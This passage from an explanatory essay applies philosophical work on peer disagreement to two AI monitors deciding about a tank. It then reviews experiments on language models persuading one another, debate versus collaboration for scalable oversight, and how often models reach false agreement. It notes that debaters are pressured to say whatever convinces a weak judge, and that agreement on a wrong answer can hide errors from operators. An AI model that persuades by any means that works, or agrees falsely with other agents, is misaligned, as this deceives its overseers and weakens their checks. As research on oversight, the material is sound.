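- Independence: any reason for discounting the peer's opinion must be independent of the disagreement itself.

Together they make up the equal-weight view, which Elga defends in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). It is the best-known form of conciliation, the position that an agent should become less confident when a peer disagrees. Philosophers usually take equal weight to mean splitting the difference, so that peers with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 both move to 0.5. The peers average their credences rather than their answers, so neither diner has to believe that the share is $44.

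The argument for Defeat starts from ordinary testimony. If someone who had not seen the bill heard from a reliable friend that each share was $45, they would have a reason to believe it. It is hard to see why the same report should lose its force for someone who has already worked out a different figure. Equal Weight follows if the force of testimony depends on the reliability of its source, since peers are equally reliable. Elga's view also covers unequal agents. Many advisers fall between experts who deserve complete deference and fools who deserve none, and their opinions should count to some degree. Given the record above, A's opinion should count for more than B's, and both agents should accept this.

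Defenders of the view also compare thinkers to thermometers. If two equally reliable thermometers read 72 and 75 in the same room, it would be irrational to trust the one reading 72 just because you are holding it. The comparison fits two monitoring programs rather well, though people may resist it.

### Why the grounds must be independent

Without Independence, A could reason that the tank is contaminated, so B is wrong to believe it is clean and must be less reliable than it seemed. A would be using its disputed conclusion to dismiss the evidence against that conclusion. It could do the same in every later dispute, and its estimate of B's reliability would keep falling without anyone checking the water. An agent should therefore update its record of a peer only from outcomes such as the laboratory culture result, not from its own judgments about who was right.

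Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, argues that we must assess opposing opinions independently of our own initial reasoning on the disputed matter. At the restaurant, you may discount your friend's answer because she has had too much to drink, or because you checked your sum twice and she didn't, but not on the grounds that the share really is $43. Similarly, A may discount B's credence because B's sensor is overdue for calibration.

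The requirement is hard to state in a way that gives the right result in every case. The philosopher Thomas Kelly imagines meeting a man who denies that the Holocaust happened because he is grossly ignorant of the evidence. Much of your reason for thinking him unreliable is your evidence that it did happen. Kelly doubts that you would have enough reason left to discount his opinion if you set that evidence aside, yet it is implausible that you should move far towards his view. The case also counts against treating every stranger as a peer until proven otherwise.

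### The case for standing firm

On the steadfast view, an agent may keep its belief when a peer disagrees. Kelly's influential 2005 argument for this view concerns peers who have the same evidence. Suppose A and B examine the same photograph of a culture plate, and A concludes that the tank is contaminated while B concludes that it is clean. Kelly would treat B's conclusion as evidence about what the photograph supports, not as evidence about the tank. B reached it from the photograph, so counting both would count the photograph twice. Even if the two agents' conclusions are evidence about the tank, they support opposite answers and cancel out. That leaves only the photograph, and if A interpreted it correctly, A has no reason to change its mind.

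Critics reply that A's own competence already supported its conclusion before it heard from B. If B's opinion cancels that support, A has less than it started with. They also argue that an expert's opinion can add to the evidence, since a forensic scientist's verdict can strengthen a case even for people who have seen the same exhibits. Kelly had abandoned the argument by 2010. It also would not apply to the original dispute over the tank, because B's 20% reflects a sample that A never tested.

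Peter van Inwagen defends steadfastness by appealing to private evidence, such as an insight that its owner cannot communicate. This defense does not suit agents that cannot share their reasons, because B also has evidence that it cannot share. Richard Feldman makes the point with two people of equally good eyesight looking at a university quad. One seems to see the dean there, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share the experience, yet Feldman thinks both should become much less confident.

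On Kelly's later position, the total evidence view, the reasonable credence depends on the original evidence as well as the peers' opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two peers misjudge it and adopt 0.7 and 0.9. If they split the difference, both move to 0.8. Kelly finds it implausible that comparing opinions could make 0.8 reasonable. According to the Encyclopedia, Christensen answers that averaging may still be the right response to the disagreement, even though the result reflects both peers' earlier mistakes.

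This answer preserves the rule, but it implies that agents can follow the rule faithfully and still agree on something false. Kelly's alternative is harder to follow because it favours whichever agent judged the evidence better, and each agent already thinks that it did. To apply it, they would have to re-examine the evidence.

### When the peer's answer is absurd

Jennifer Lackey describes a case in which she and Harry, a colleague of six years, are counting how many people from their department will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so Lackey says that makes four. Harry replies that two and two do not make four. If Harry is a peer, the equal-weight view seems to require Lackey to suspend judgement about elementary arithmetic.

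A steadfast thinker can avoid this result, but only by following a rule that would also let the diner stay confident in $43. The total evidence view distinguishes the cases better, because the evidence that two and two make four is overwhelming, unlike the evidence from a quick mental sum. Lackey's explanation is that someone whose belief was already highly justified may conclude that the other person is not a peer after all.

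High justification cannot be the whole explanation, as Christensen shows with an example of a lottery with a million tickets. You are almost certain that your friend's ticket has lost. You add up the numbers printed on it, compare the total with the winning number, and find no match. Your friend does the same sum and says, "I won!" You were extremely well justified in believing the ticket had lost, but it would be wrong to dismiss your friend's claim.

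In Harry's case, Lackey can tell that she is alert and sincere, but she cannot be as sure that he is. When an answer is so strange that one of them must be malfunctioning badly, this difference makes it more likely to be Harry. Her information about herself does not depend on the disputed sum, so a defender of conciliation can use it without violating Independence.

An artificial agent can have similar grounds. Suppose B reports that a 10,000-litre tank contains 15,000 litres. If the plant's records show that impossible readings nearly always come from broken sensors, A can discount the report without relying on its own estimate of the water level. A also has something like Lackey's advantage if it can read its own fault log but not B's. The absurd case therefore does not refute conciliation, but it does show that a track record from years of ordinary disputes is little evidence of who is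 right when one agent gives an impossible answer.

### What averaging does to the tank

If A and B averaged their probabilities, they would agree on 55%, but averaging discards information, and their pooled readings support 69%. If a false alarm is one and a half times as bad as a miss, the threshold for closing the tank is 60%. The agents would therefore leave the tank open even though their combined evidence justifies closing it.

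Part of the loss comes from giving B's weaker test the same weight as A's, but averaging can also lose information between true peers. Suppose two agents each run a test as good as A's, and both get a positive result. Each is then 90% confident, so averaging leaves them at 90%. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%, if the agents err independently, which copies of one model may not. If one test is positive and the other negative, averaging 90% and 10% gives 50%, which matches the pooled evidence because the two results are equally strong.

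The result can also depend on whether the agents average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a third test has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of contamination. If A and B update on it separately and then average, they reach 74%. If they average first and then update, they reach 83%. An agent with all three readings would be at 90%. Averaging is thus a fallback for agents that can neither share their evidence nor consult a record of their past disputes. With the record, B could move straight to 69%.

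### Peers who reject conciliation

Conciliation is the view that you should abandon a belief when a peer disagrees. Many able philosophers reject it, which creates a problem for anyone who accepts it. *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation* (Knoks, 2021) gives an example. In it, you believe in both free will and conciliation. Your friend Milo, a metaphysician, denies that free will exists, and your friend Evelyn, an epistemologist, rejects conciliation. Since Milo disagrees with you, you should abandon your belief in free will. But you should also abandon conciliation because Evelyn disagrees with it, and then you no longer seem to have a reason to give way to Milo.

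Elga argued in 2010 that conciliation therefore gives inconsistent advice. He compared it to a consumer magazine that recommends buying only toaster X, but also recommends following another magazine, which recommends only toaster Y. His solution was to exempt disagreements about conciliation itself. Another solution is to deny that the critics of conciliation are peers. Weatherson, in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, considers the suggestion that Kelly and Ralph Wedgwood must have a blind spot about disagreement because they do not accept the arguments for equal weight. Discounting their views for that reason comes close to judging them by the disputed conclusion, which Independence forbids.

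Knoks answers the objection with a formal model of a reasoner that follows two default rules. If its best reasoning supports a claim, it accepts the claim. If a peer genuinely disagrees, it stops relying on that reasoning. The reasoner follows the rule about peers only while it accepts conciliation. Evelyn's disagreement then produces a loop. Accepting conciliation activates the rule about peers, the rule removes the reasoner's grounds for accepting conciliation, and without those grounds the rule is no longer active. In the first version of the model, no stable set of rules exists, and every statement follows.

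Knoks fixes this by having the reasoner compare whole arguments and keep a set that counters every attack on it. The reasoner now gives up its belief in both free will and conciliation. This is consistent but looks strange, because the reasoner defers to Milo without accepting the view that gave it a reason to defer.

To explain this result, Knoks adds degrees of confidence. An argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and a weaker argument cannot defeat a stronger one. The reasoner abandons its view on free will only if it is no more confident in its reasoning about free will than it is in conciliation and in the disagreement with Milo being genuine. Whether it also abandons conciliation depends on how confident it is in that view and in the disagreement with Evelyn. Giving up both can make sense, because if a reasoner trusted its reasoning about conciliation more than its reasoning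 about free will, and now doubts its reasoning about conciliation, it would be odd to fall back on its reasoning about free will.

The solution has drawbacks. It lets a reasoner keep its belief in free will while being highly confident that a peer genuinely disagrees, and a referee objected that this is not conciliation at all. Knoks also accepts that most advocates of conciliation probably cannot hold their view rationally, because the view has so many distinguished critics.

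The objection is less of a problem for A because, as Clayton Littlejohn points out, a thinker can suspend judgement when peers disagree without having any attitude towards conciliation. A is in that position if an engineer has programmed it to average. But the engineer still has to choose a rule, and the experts disagree about which one to choose.

### When a group gains from steadfastness

Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, argues that the right response to an equal who disagrees depends on what the belief is for. Everett and his brother compete at estimating square roots in 30 seconds, and each has won about half of the decided rounds. When their answers differ, Everett suspends belief. But he keeps his position when an equally able friend disagrees with him about philosophy. Everett thinks people who have to act should believe whatever is most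 probable on all their evidence, including the opinions of peers. He thinks people working on a hard problem over many years should follow their own reasoning, because a community makes progress when its members develop and criticize rival ideas.

*The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, uses a simulation to examine when steadfastness helps a group. Groups of 3 to 12 agents try to discover which of two options succeeds more often. The success rates are 0.501 and 0.500, so it takes a lot of data to tell them apart. In each of 10,000 rounds, every agent tests one option 1,000 times, shares the results, and updates on everybody's data. The agents then reveal their estimates of the success rates. Steadfast agents ignore one another's estimates. In one version, conciliatory agents average the estimates. In another, they keep their own but hold them less firmly, so new data changes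 them more. A group succeeds if all its members end up choosing the better option.

Justin and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. The results depended on how the agents chose what to test:

| How agents choose an option | Result |
|---|---|
| Always test the one that looks better | Steadfast groups succeed significantly more often |
| Test the one that looks worse 0.5% of the time | Steadfast and conciliatory groups do equally well |
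| Switch only after the other has looked better for 10 rounds | Steadfast groups do best |
| Switch only after 50 rounds | In groups of ten, 95.7% of steadfast and 93.1% of conciliatory groups succeed |

Agents that average their estimates all favour the same option. If early results mislead them and they always test their favourite, none of them collects the data that would correct the mistake. Steadfast agents disagree for longer, so some of them keep testing the other option. Averaging does no harm if agents occasionally and deliberately test the option that looks worse, because they then collect the same data.

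The simulation does not support ignoring evidence, because even the steadfast agents updated on all the shared data. It also does not show what a few steadfast members would add to a conciliatory group, since everyone in a simulated group followed the same rule. An earlier model by Igor Douven provides a different reason for steadfastness. Steadfast agents got moderately close to the truth sooner, although conciliatory agents ended up closer. All agents in that model gathered evidence in the same way whatever they believed, so the model could not show the danger of everybody testing the same option.

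An agent can change its belief without changing what it investigates. Justin and colleagues note that a scientist may suspend judgement on a hypothesis because a peer disagrees, but keep gathering evidence about it. A and B could likewise set the valve according to a shared credence while A keeps sampling the inlet it suspects and B keeps sampling elsewhere.

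## Persuasion by exchanging reasons

A and B can average their credences without finding out why they differ. If each can state its reasons in a form the other can check, they can look for the mistake instead. A might learn that B took its sample from a pipe that bypasses the tank, or B might learn that A's sample bottle was dirty. But an agent may change its mind because the other argues well, even if the other is wrong. Researchers have tested how often this happens by having language models, the systems behind chatbots, argue with one another over questions with known answers.

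### Persuasion, inquiry and negotiation

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classify conversations by their starting situation and their goal. Persuasion starts from a conflict of opinion and aims to resolve it by argument. Inquiry starts from an open question and aims to answer it with proof that all participants accept. Negotiation starts from a conflict of interests and aims at a deal that everyone can live with.

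Whether a move is good depends on the type of dialogue. In persuasion, each agent tries to derive its conclusion from the other's commitments, which are the statements the other has accepted so far in the conversation. Suppose B has accepted that an overdue sensor gives unreliable readings. If A can get B to accept that B's sensor is overdue, B must either give up its reading or take back something it accepted. In an inquiry, A and B would set their opinions aside and build only on what they had already established. In a negotiation, B might offer to treat the tank as contaminated today if A defers to B tomorrow, although this bargain has no bearing on whether the water is contaminated.

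A conversation can move from one type to another. If A and B discover while arguing that nobody has tested the inlet, they should stop arguing and test it. A shift from persuasion to negotiation is more harmful, because the agents may settle on a compromise that neither has evidence for, and an operator who reads the transcript could mistake it for a considered judgement.

### Choosing which belief to contest

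Agents that disagree about a claim often also disagree about several of the reasons for it, so they must decide where to start. Jennifer Chu-Carroll and Sandra Carberry give a procedure for this in *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* (1995). They call the process negotiation, but in Walton and Krabbe's terms it is persuasion, since the agents dispute what is true and either may change its mind. The agents must not mislead each other or hold back information for later use.

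One agent proposes some beliefs, and the other evaluates them and proposes a modification if it does not accept them. The first agent then evaluates the modification in the same way, which can start another cycle within the first. This can continue for as long as the agents have something to dispute.

In Chu-Carroll and Carberry's example, a computer system believes that Dr Smith is teaching a course on AI next semester. The user replies that Smith is not teaching it, because he is going on sabbatical next year. The system represents this reply as a tree, with the claim that Smith is not teaching the course at the top and the claim about his sabbatical below it as support.

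The system evaluates the proposal starting at the bottom of the tree. It grades each of its own beliefs as warranted, strong or weak, based on factors such as the expertise of whoever supplied it. A piece of evidence consists of a belief and a link from that belief to a conclusion, and is only as strong as the weaker of the two. The system has warranted evidence that Smith has postponed his sabbatical until 1997. It also has strong evidence that he will not be visiting IBM next year, and IBM may be the only place he wants to spend a sabbatical. It therefore rejects the claim that he is going on sabbatical. It accepts the link, because people on sabbatical do not teach, but the link supports the conclusion only if the premise holds, so the system keeps its original belief about the course. If the evidence on the two sides had been nearly equal, the system would have asked for more information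 before deciding.

**Choosing the target.** If the system had accepted the claim about teaching, it would have left the sabbatical alone, because the agents do not need to agree on the reasons for a claim they both accept. As it is, the system predicts how the user would respond to various challenges and works through these options in order:

1. If refuting the user's evidence would be enough to change the user's mind, contest the smallest set of evidence that would do it.
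2. Otherwise, if direct evidence against the main claim would be enough, contest the main claim.
3. Otherwise, if both together would be enough, contest both.
4. Otherwise, there is nothing worth contesting with the evidence available.

The first option works here, so the system contests the sabbatical.

**Choosing the evidence.** The system first checks whether simply stating its belief would convince the user. Here it would not, because the user seemed sure of the sabbatical. The system then looks for chains of reasons that would. Among these it prefers the evidence it is most confident in, then evidence that is new to the user, then the chain with the fewest beliefs. It replies that Smith is not going on sabbatical next year, because he has postponed it until 1997.

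The same procedure works in the tank example. Suppose B believes the water is clean because somebody flushed the tank at noon, but A has a valve log showing that nobody did. A should dispute that the flush happened and cite the log, which B can check, before arguing about whether the water is clean.

Much of this procedure depends on predicting what will change the other agent's mind, which may not be what bears most on the truth. Preferring well-supported evidence narrows this difference, but the system selects only evidence that supports its own position. The 69% credence in contamination requires both readings, so A and B also need to volunteer evidence against their own positions. Chu-Carroll and Carberry illustrate the procedure with a worked example but do not test how often it leads agents to the truth.

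### Which arguments survive

Once the agents have stated their arguments, they need a way to decide which ones to accept. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published an influential method that represents the arguments as a graph. Each argument is a point, with an arrow to every argument it attacks. The method uses no other information about the arguments, such as who made them or how well they were expressed.

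A set of arguments is acceptable as a joint position, or "admissible", if no member attacks another member and the set strikes back at every outside attacker. A graph may have several such sets. The most cautious way to choose among them accepts only what the graph forces on everyone:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers are all among the rejected ones.
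4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes, and leave the remaining arguments undecided.

Suppose that A and B produce these arguments, one after another:

- Positive: A's sample tested positive, so the tank is contaminated.
- Negative: B's sample tested negative, so the tank is clean.
- Overdue: B's sensor is overdue for calibration, so its reading should not count.
- Log: the maintenance log shows that an engineer calibrated B's sensor yesterday, so it is not overdue.
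- Sterile: A's test also reads positive on sterile water, so A's reading should not count.

| After adding | New attack | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and Negative | each attacks the other | none | none | Positive, Negative |
| Overdue | on Negative | Overdue, Positive | Negative | none |
| Log | on Overdue | Log | Overdue | Positive, Negative |
| Sterile | on Positive | Log, Sterile, Negative | Overdue, Positive | none |

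At first the two readings attack each other and the graph favours neither. The calibration argument breaks the tie in A's favour by removing the only attack on A's reading, although it adds no evidence of contamination. The maintenance log then restores the tie. Finally, a single new attack on A's reading leaves B's argument as the only surviving one about the water. An agent that had committed permanently to the conclusion in the second row would have been wrong, so agents need to recalculate whenever a new argument arrives.

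The graph is less useful for weighing two sound readings. In the first row, the readings tie even though A's test is stronger. The agents could give the arguments different strengths, as Knoks's reasoner does, and accept the stronger reading, but the graph still wouldn't show that the probability of "contaminated" is only 69%. A and B can combine the two methods by using the graph to decide which readings count and then multiplying the likelihood ratios of those readings.

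An agent's eloquence doesn't affect the graph, but its skill at finding arguments does. An argument survives as long as nobody has answered it, even if it is false. If nobody had opened the maintenance log, the false claim that B's sensor was overdue would have stood, and A would have won because of it.

### An experiment in changing minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, tests whether models find the truth more often when they are allowed to change their positions. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One proposal is debate, in which two systems defend opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Its supporters hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a debater has a reason to say whatever the judge will find convincing.

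Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of models as consultants: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They gave each pair difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept 620 questions on which the two consultants gave different answers and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker models that answered only 11–26% correctly without help, depending on the questions.

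In the debates, each consultant had to defend its original answer for five rounds. In the collaborative version, each consultant read the other's answer and reasoning, listed every point on which they disagreed, and stated which side had the stronger argument on each. It then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The conversation ended when they agreed or after five turns.

The conflicts were listed to find the crux, the premise or inference that a disagreement depends on. One question was to find the key intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, and at one point reached 24 by multiplying 3 by 7 and adding 3. The crux is whether that calculation uses all four numbers, and even a weak judge can check that it leaves out a 7. The debate rules did not allow GPT-4o to concede,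 and it defended its answer to the end, partly by arguing that it avoided fractions.

The table gives the average accuracy of each method.

| Method | Both pairs | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Judge with separate advice from both consultants | 57.0% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Judge after collaborative resolution | 62.1% | 56.5% | 67.6% |
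| Better consultant alone | 64.6% | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 percentage points overall and in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, pair and question set. The difference was statistically significant in eight of those 10.

But after a debate, the judge scored slightly below the 50% it would have scored by tossing a coin between the two consultants' answers. The better consultant of each pair, answering alone, also beat collaboration on average. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge did better when it read each consultant's separate advice than when the consultants discussed the question. GLM and Kimi were the only pair that reached the correct answer more often together than the better of them did alone.

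Jiang and colleagues ran a further test in which an operator could not do well simply by finding out which consultant was better and following it. They discarded questions until each consultant in a pair was right about half the time, so always following the same one would score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, collaboration then scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%. This is better evidence for collaboration than the headline result, because it suggests that the consultants gained from each other's reasons and did not merely defer to the stronger model. The exception was again GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where collaboration scored only 34–36%.

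Collaboration's advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. Jiang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, ranking three judges on each question set by how well they did without help. On average, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with collaboration than with debate, while the two stronger tiers scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. A capable judge can learn from hearing both sides argue, and it can't do that if the consultants agree on an answer first.

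### How often the agents agreed on a wrong answer

Of the 619 completed conversations with GPT-4o-mini as judge, 607 ended with the consultants in agreement. The judge could reject their shared answer but did so only twice. The judge's accuracy therefore mostly measures how often the consultants agreed on the correct answer.

This lets us estimate the number of false agreements, in which agents end their disagreement by settling on a wrong answer. The reported percentages correspond to 390 right answers and 229 wrong ones. At most 12 of the wrong answers came from conversations that ended without agreement, and the judge's two rejections could raise or lower the count by two. The consultants therefore agreed on a wrong answer 215 to 231 times, or in 35–38% of their agreements.

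The worst results came from GPT-4o and Claude on the 88 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude's original answer was right on 56 of them, but after the discussion the judge was right on 34.

Agreement on a wrong answer can be worse than the disagreement it replaces. The two consultants' disagreement showed that at least one of them was wrong and that the question needed checking, and their agreement removed that warning. If A persuaded B of the wrong answer about the tank, an operator would see two monitors reporting the same thing and have less reason to test the water again.

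Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or abandoned a right or wrong answer, counting every turn. Dividing these figures gives the rates below, which show whether the models were more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones.

| Model | Abandoned its answer when wrong | Abandoned its answer when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
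| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o almost always gave up its answer, whether it was right or wrong. This still improved its accuracy, because it was wrong more often than Claude, but its partner could have achieved the same result by stating an answer without any argument. Claude changed its answer less readily and was only slightly better at judging when it should. Kimi was much less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, which helps to explain why its pair did well. Jiang and colleagues also link true agreement to how closely a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

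They also tried to make the consultants more persuasive. A consultant wrote two or four versions of each message, and the other model picked the one it judged most convincing, whether or not it was true. On GPQA, accuracy started at 67.5% and ended between 66.7% and 71.4%. A modest increase in persuasiveness therefore made little difference here, but choosing the best of four drafts is a weak test of what a model trained to persuade might do. They also assumed that both consultants were honestly trying to find the answer.

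### Skill and conviction

Researchers can separate debating skill from truth by having the same models argue both sides of a question. If one model still wins more often, being on the right side cannot explain its success. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used this method with moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, including whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

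They first asked four models for their own views, repeating and rephrasing the questions. They kept the 145 of 300 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another in pairs, with three turns each and Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In the main format, both debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously in each round, and each model defended both sides of every question.

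Skill clearly affected who won. OpenAI's o3 had a win rate of 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4, its closest competitor. The answer being defended also mattered, since the judge chose the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts, regardless of which model defended it. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior opinions played a substantial part in this.

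In a second format, the debaters took turns, and the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one of the pairings. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and always spoke last. A and B could avoid this advantage by sending their arguments at the same time.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given beforehand. If agents' beliefs tend to be true, this gives truth an advantage. But the questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not show whether the judge was right more often as a result. Carro and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments from the same debater. It rated the arguments against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though debaters were less persuasive when making them.

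In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues (2025) assigned beliefs to models instead of measuring them. They wrote statements into a "belief box" in each model's instructions and gave each statement a strength from 1 to 5. In one experiment, a persuader tried to change a target's view about whether somebody had broken a professional rule. They set the target's belief to strength 5 but instructed the target to be very open-minded. The persuader always argued for the same conclusion, but its belief box either supported that conclusion, opposed it or was empty.

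In all three models tested (Llama-3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini), persuaders changed the target's belief more when they held the belief they were defending, and most when they held it strongly. Persuaders that held the opposite belief did worse, and in two of the three models they did worse still when they held it strongly. The conclusion was the same each time, so the difference came from the persuader's conviction and cannot be explained by the conclusion's truth. The researchers had created that conviction with a line of text. If a faulty sensor wrote "the tank is clean" into B's instructions, B might well become a better advocate for a false claim.

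In a further experiment, Bilgin and colleagues measured how often models abandon a correct answer. They gave a target model the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and had it discuss the question for four rounds with one or three peers who all held the same wrong answer. They instructed every agent to be very open-minded. With one peer, Llama-3.3 and Phi-4 changed their belief about 18% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 3% of the time.

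With three opponents instead of one, the rates fell to about 15% for the first two models and below 1% for GPT-4o-mini. On the questions about professional rules, Phi-4 yielded more to larger groups, changing its belief 35% of the time with one opponent and 47% with four, while Llama-3.3 yielded less to them. Bilgin and colleagues conclude that larger groups exert more influence, but their figures support this only for some models and questions.

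### When discussion adds nothing to a count of answers

In the experiments with pairs, the agents had to talk because they could not outvote each other. With more agents, researchers can compare discussion with a count of the original answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions from seven collections covering arithmetic, medicine, logic and other topics. They then either took the most common answer immediately or let the copies read and respond to one another's answers before the count.

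Voting immediately did better on average than voting after discussion. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent scored 72.1%, an immediate vote 76.9%, and a vote after two rounds of discussion among all five agents 73.8%. After five rounds, the score fell to 70.5%, below the single agent's. Llama3.1-8B scored 62.0%, 72.4%, 69.3% and 67.6% under the same four conditions. On simple arithmetic, Qwen's copies scored 99% when they voted immediately and 67% when they first talked for five rounds. Discussion did slightly better on some sets of questions, including those about professional medicine for Qwen.

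Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent assigns a weight to each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When the agent hears a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Suppose an agent has 6 units behind the right answer and 4 behind a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. Its peer has the same beliefs, and therefore gives the right answer 60% of the time. If the peer does so, the agent's belief rises to 7/11, or about 64%. If not, it falls to 6/11, or about 55%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by how often they occur, is

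0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

The discussion changes the agent's belief but does not, on average, move it towards the truth. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The proof applies only to agents that update as the model describes, adding the same weight for every answer they hear, however good or bad the argument for it. A and B could do better if one of them produced a maintenance log that the other could check. The test scores suggest that small language models often come close to ignoring the quality of arguments. Choi and colleagues also report that discussion improves when they change the procedure to give correct answers more influence than misleading ones.

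The best procedure may depend on the type of question. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares rules for ending a discussion between models and reports that requiring consensus improved results by 2.8% on tests of knowledge, while voting improved them by 13.2% on tests of reasoning. A vote between A and B would tie, so they would need to bring in other agents. How much this helps depends on whether those agents make the same mistakes.

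### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

It is tempting to fix false agreement by making agents more stubborn. But an agent that never changes its mind will also keep its mistakes. The effect of a discussion on an agent's accuracy is

(share of answers that are wrong × rate of abandoning wrong answers) − (share that are right × rate of abandoning right answers),

assuming that whenever it abandons a wrong answer it adopts the right one, as in a dispute between two answers of which one is correct.

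Suppose an agent is right in half of its disputes. If it is equally likely to give way whether it is right or wrong, its accuracy stays at 50%, however often it yields. Giving way 80% of the time gains it 40 percentage points of accuracy and loses it 40, while giving way 20% of the time gains it 10 and loses it 10. But if it abandons 80% of its wrong answers and only 20% of its right ones, its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%.

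Telling a model to be open-minded does not produce this kind of discrimination. When Bilgin and colleagues gave models stronger instructions to be open-minded, the models switched more often from the worse view to the better one, but also from the better view to the worse one. GPT-4o-mini resisted persuasion when its peers were wrong, but it also strongly resisted when its own position was the weaker one.

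In 2024, Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal trained language models on both cases where they should resist an argument and cases where they should accept one, rewarding each ability directly. Training on only one kind of case made models worse at the other. Training on both also made models more reliable partners in a discussion, since the result of a strong and a weak model working together depended less on which of them answered first.

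An operator could assemble similar training cases from the plant's own records. Whenever A and B disagreed and a laboratory later established the truth, the operator can tell which agent should have held its position and which should have given way. The training should reward each agent for the accuracy of its final credence. Rewarding agreement would encourage false agreement, and rewarding an agent for winning would encourage it to persuade by any means that worked. The operator could also add misleading arguments for true conclusions, so that the agents don't learn to accept a bad argument just because its conclusion is true.

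Even a well-trained agent can only judge an argument by what it can check. If A claims that B's sensor is overdue for calibration, B can look up the date in the maintenance log. But if A claims that the sensor has drifted since its last calibration, arguing can't settle the point, and B would do better to run its test on water whose condition it already knows.

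## Self-testing for the source of the error

When A and B argue over whether B's sensor has drifted, they are arguing about how far B can trust its own instrument, no longer about the water. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning or perception "higher-order evidence". Unlike a positive test, a missed calibration date is not evidence about the tank, but it gives B a reason to put less weight on its reading.

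### Why a conflict suggests a fault

A disagreement can be higher-order evidence. Bringsjord and colleagues give an example in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*. Alice sees a blue cube on a table, while Bob, who is wearing glasses, insists that it is an orange sphere. Deductive logic alone cannot settle the matter, and neither can be sure about conditions such as the lighting. But the disagreement gives Alice a new reason to wonder about the lighting and Bob a reason to wonder about his glasses.

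This reason is stronger when working agents disagree less often. Suppose A and B each have an independent 2% chance of being faulty, and a faulty agent's answers are unrelated to the water, so it disagrees with the other agent half the time. With the tests described earlier, working agents disagree on 26% of tanks, so a disagreement raises each agent's chance of being faulty only from 2% to about 4%. If both tests were 99% accurate, working agents would disagree on only 2% of tanks, and a disagreement would raise that chance to about 26%. Accurate agents have more reason to check themselves when they disagree, because their disagreements are less likely to be ordinary misreadings.

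### Three kinds of self-test

B can check its test against a known reference by running it on a bottle of sterile water and a bottle to which an engineer has added bacteria. It needs both, because a sensor stuck on "clean" would pass the sterile bottle every time. It also needs more than one bottle of each. Even when working properly, B's test misses 20% of contaminated samples, so a single miss proves little. But a working test would miss five or more of ten contaminated bottles only about 3% of the time.

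**Re-deriving the conclusion by another route.** A might estimate the risk of contamination from the chlorine level and the flow through the inlet, without using its sample. The new route has to avoid whatever may have caused an error in the old one. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two language models 100 trivia questions and then had each model answer every question three more times. All three extra answers supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The study is small, but it shows how an agent that repeats its reasoning and gets the same result may only have repeated its mistake.

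**Comparing past confidence with past accuracy.** Suppose A has been 90% confident of contamination on 200 occasions, and a laboratory confirmed it on 140 of them. A was right only 70% of the time, so it should lower its 90% to 70%. Starting from a prior of 50%, combining A's corrected 70% with B's negative reading gives about a 37% probability of contamination, instead of 69% without the correction. If the threshold for closing the valve is 50%, the valve now stays open. This check can work even if A cannot inspect its own reasoning, but it does not show which part of A is faulty, and it will miss a fault that began after the record ends.

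### Working out which agent is faulty

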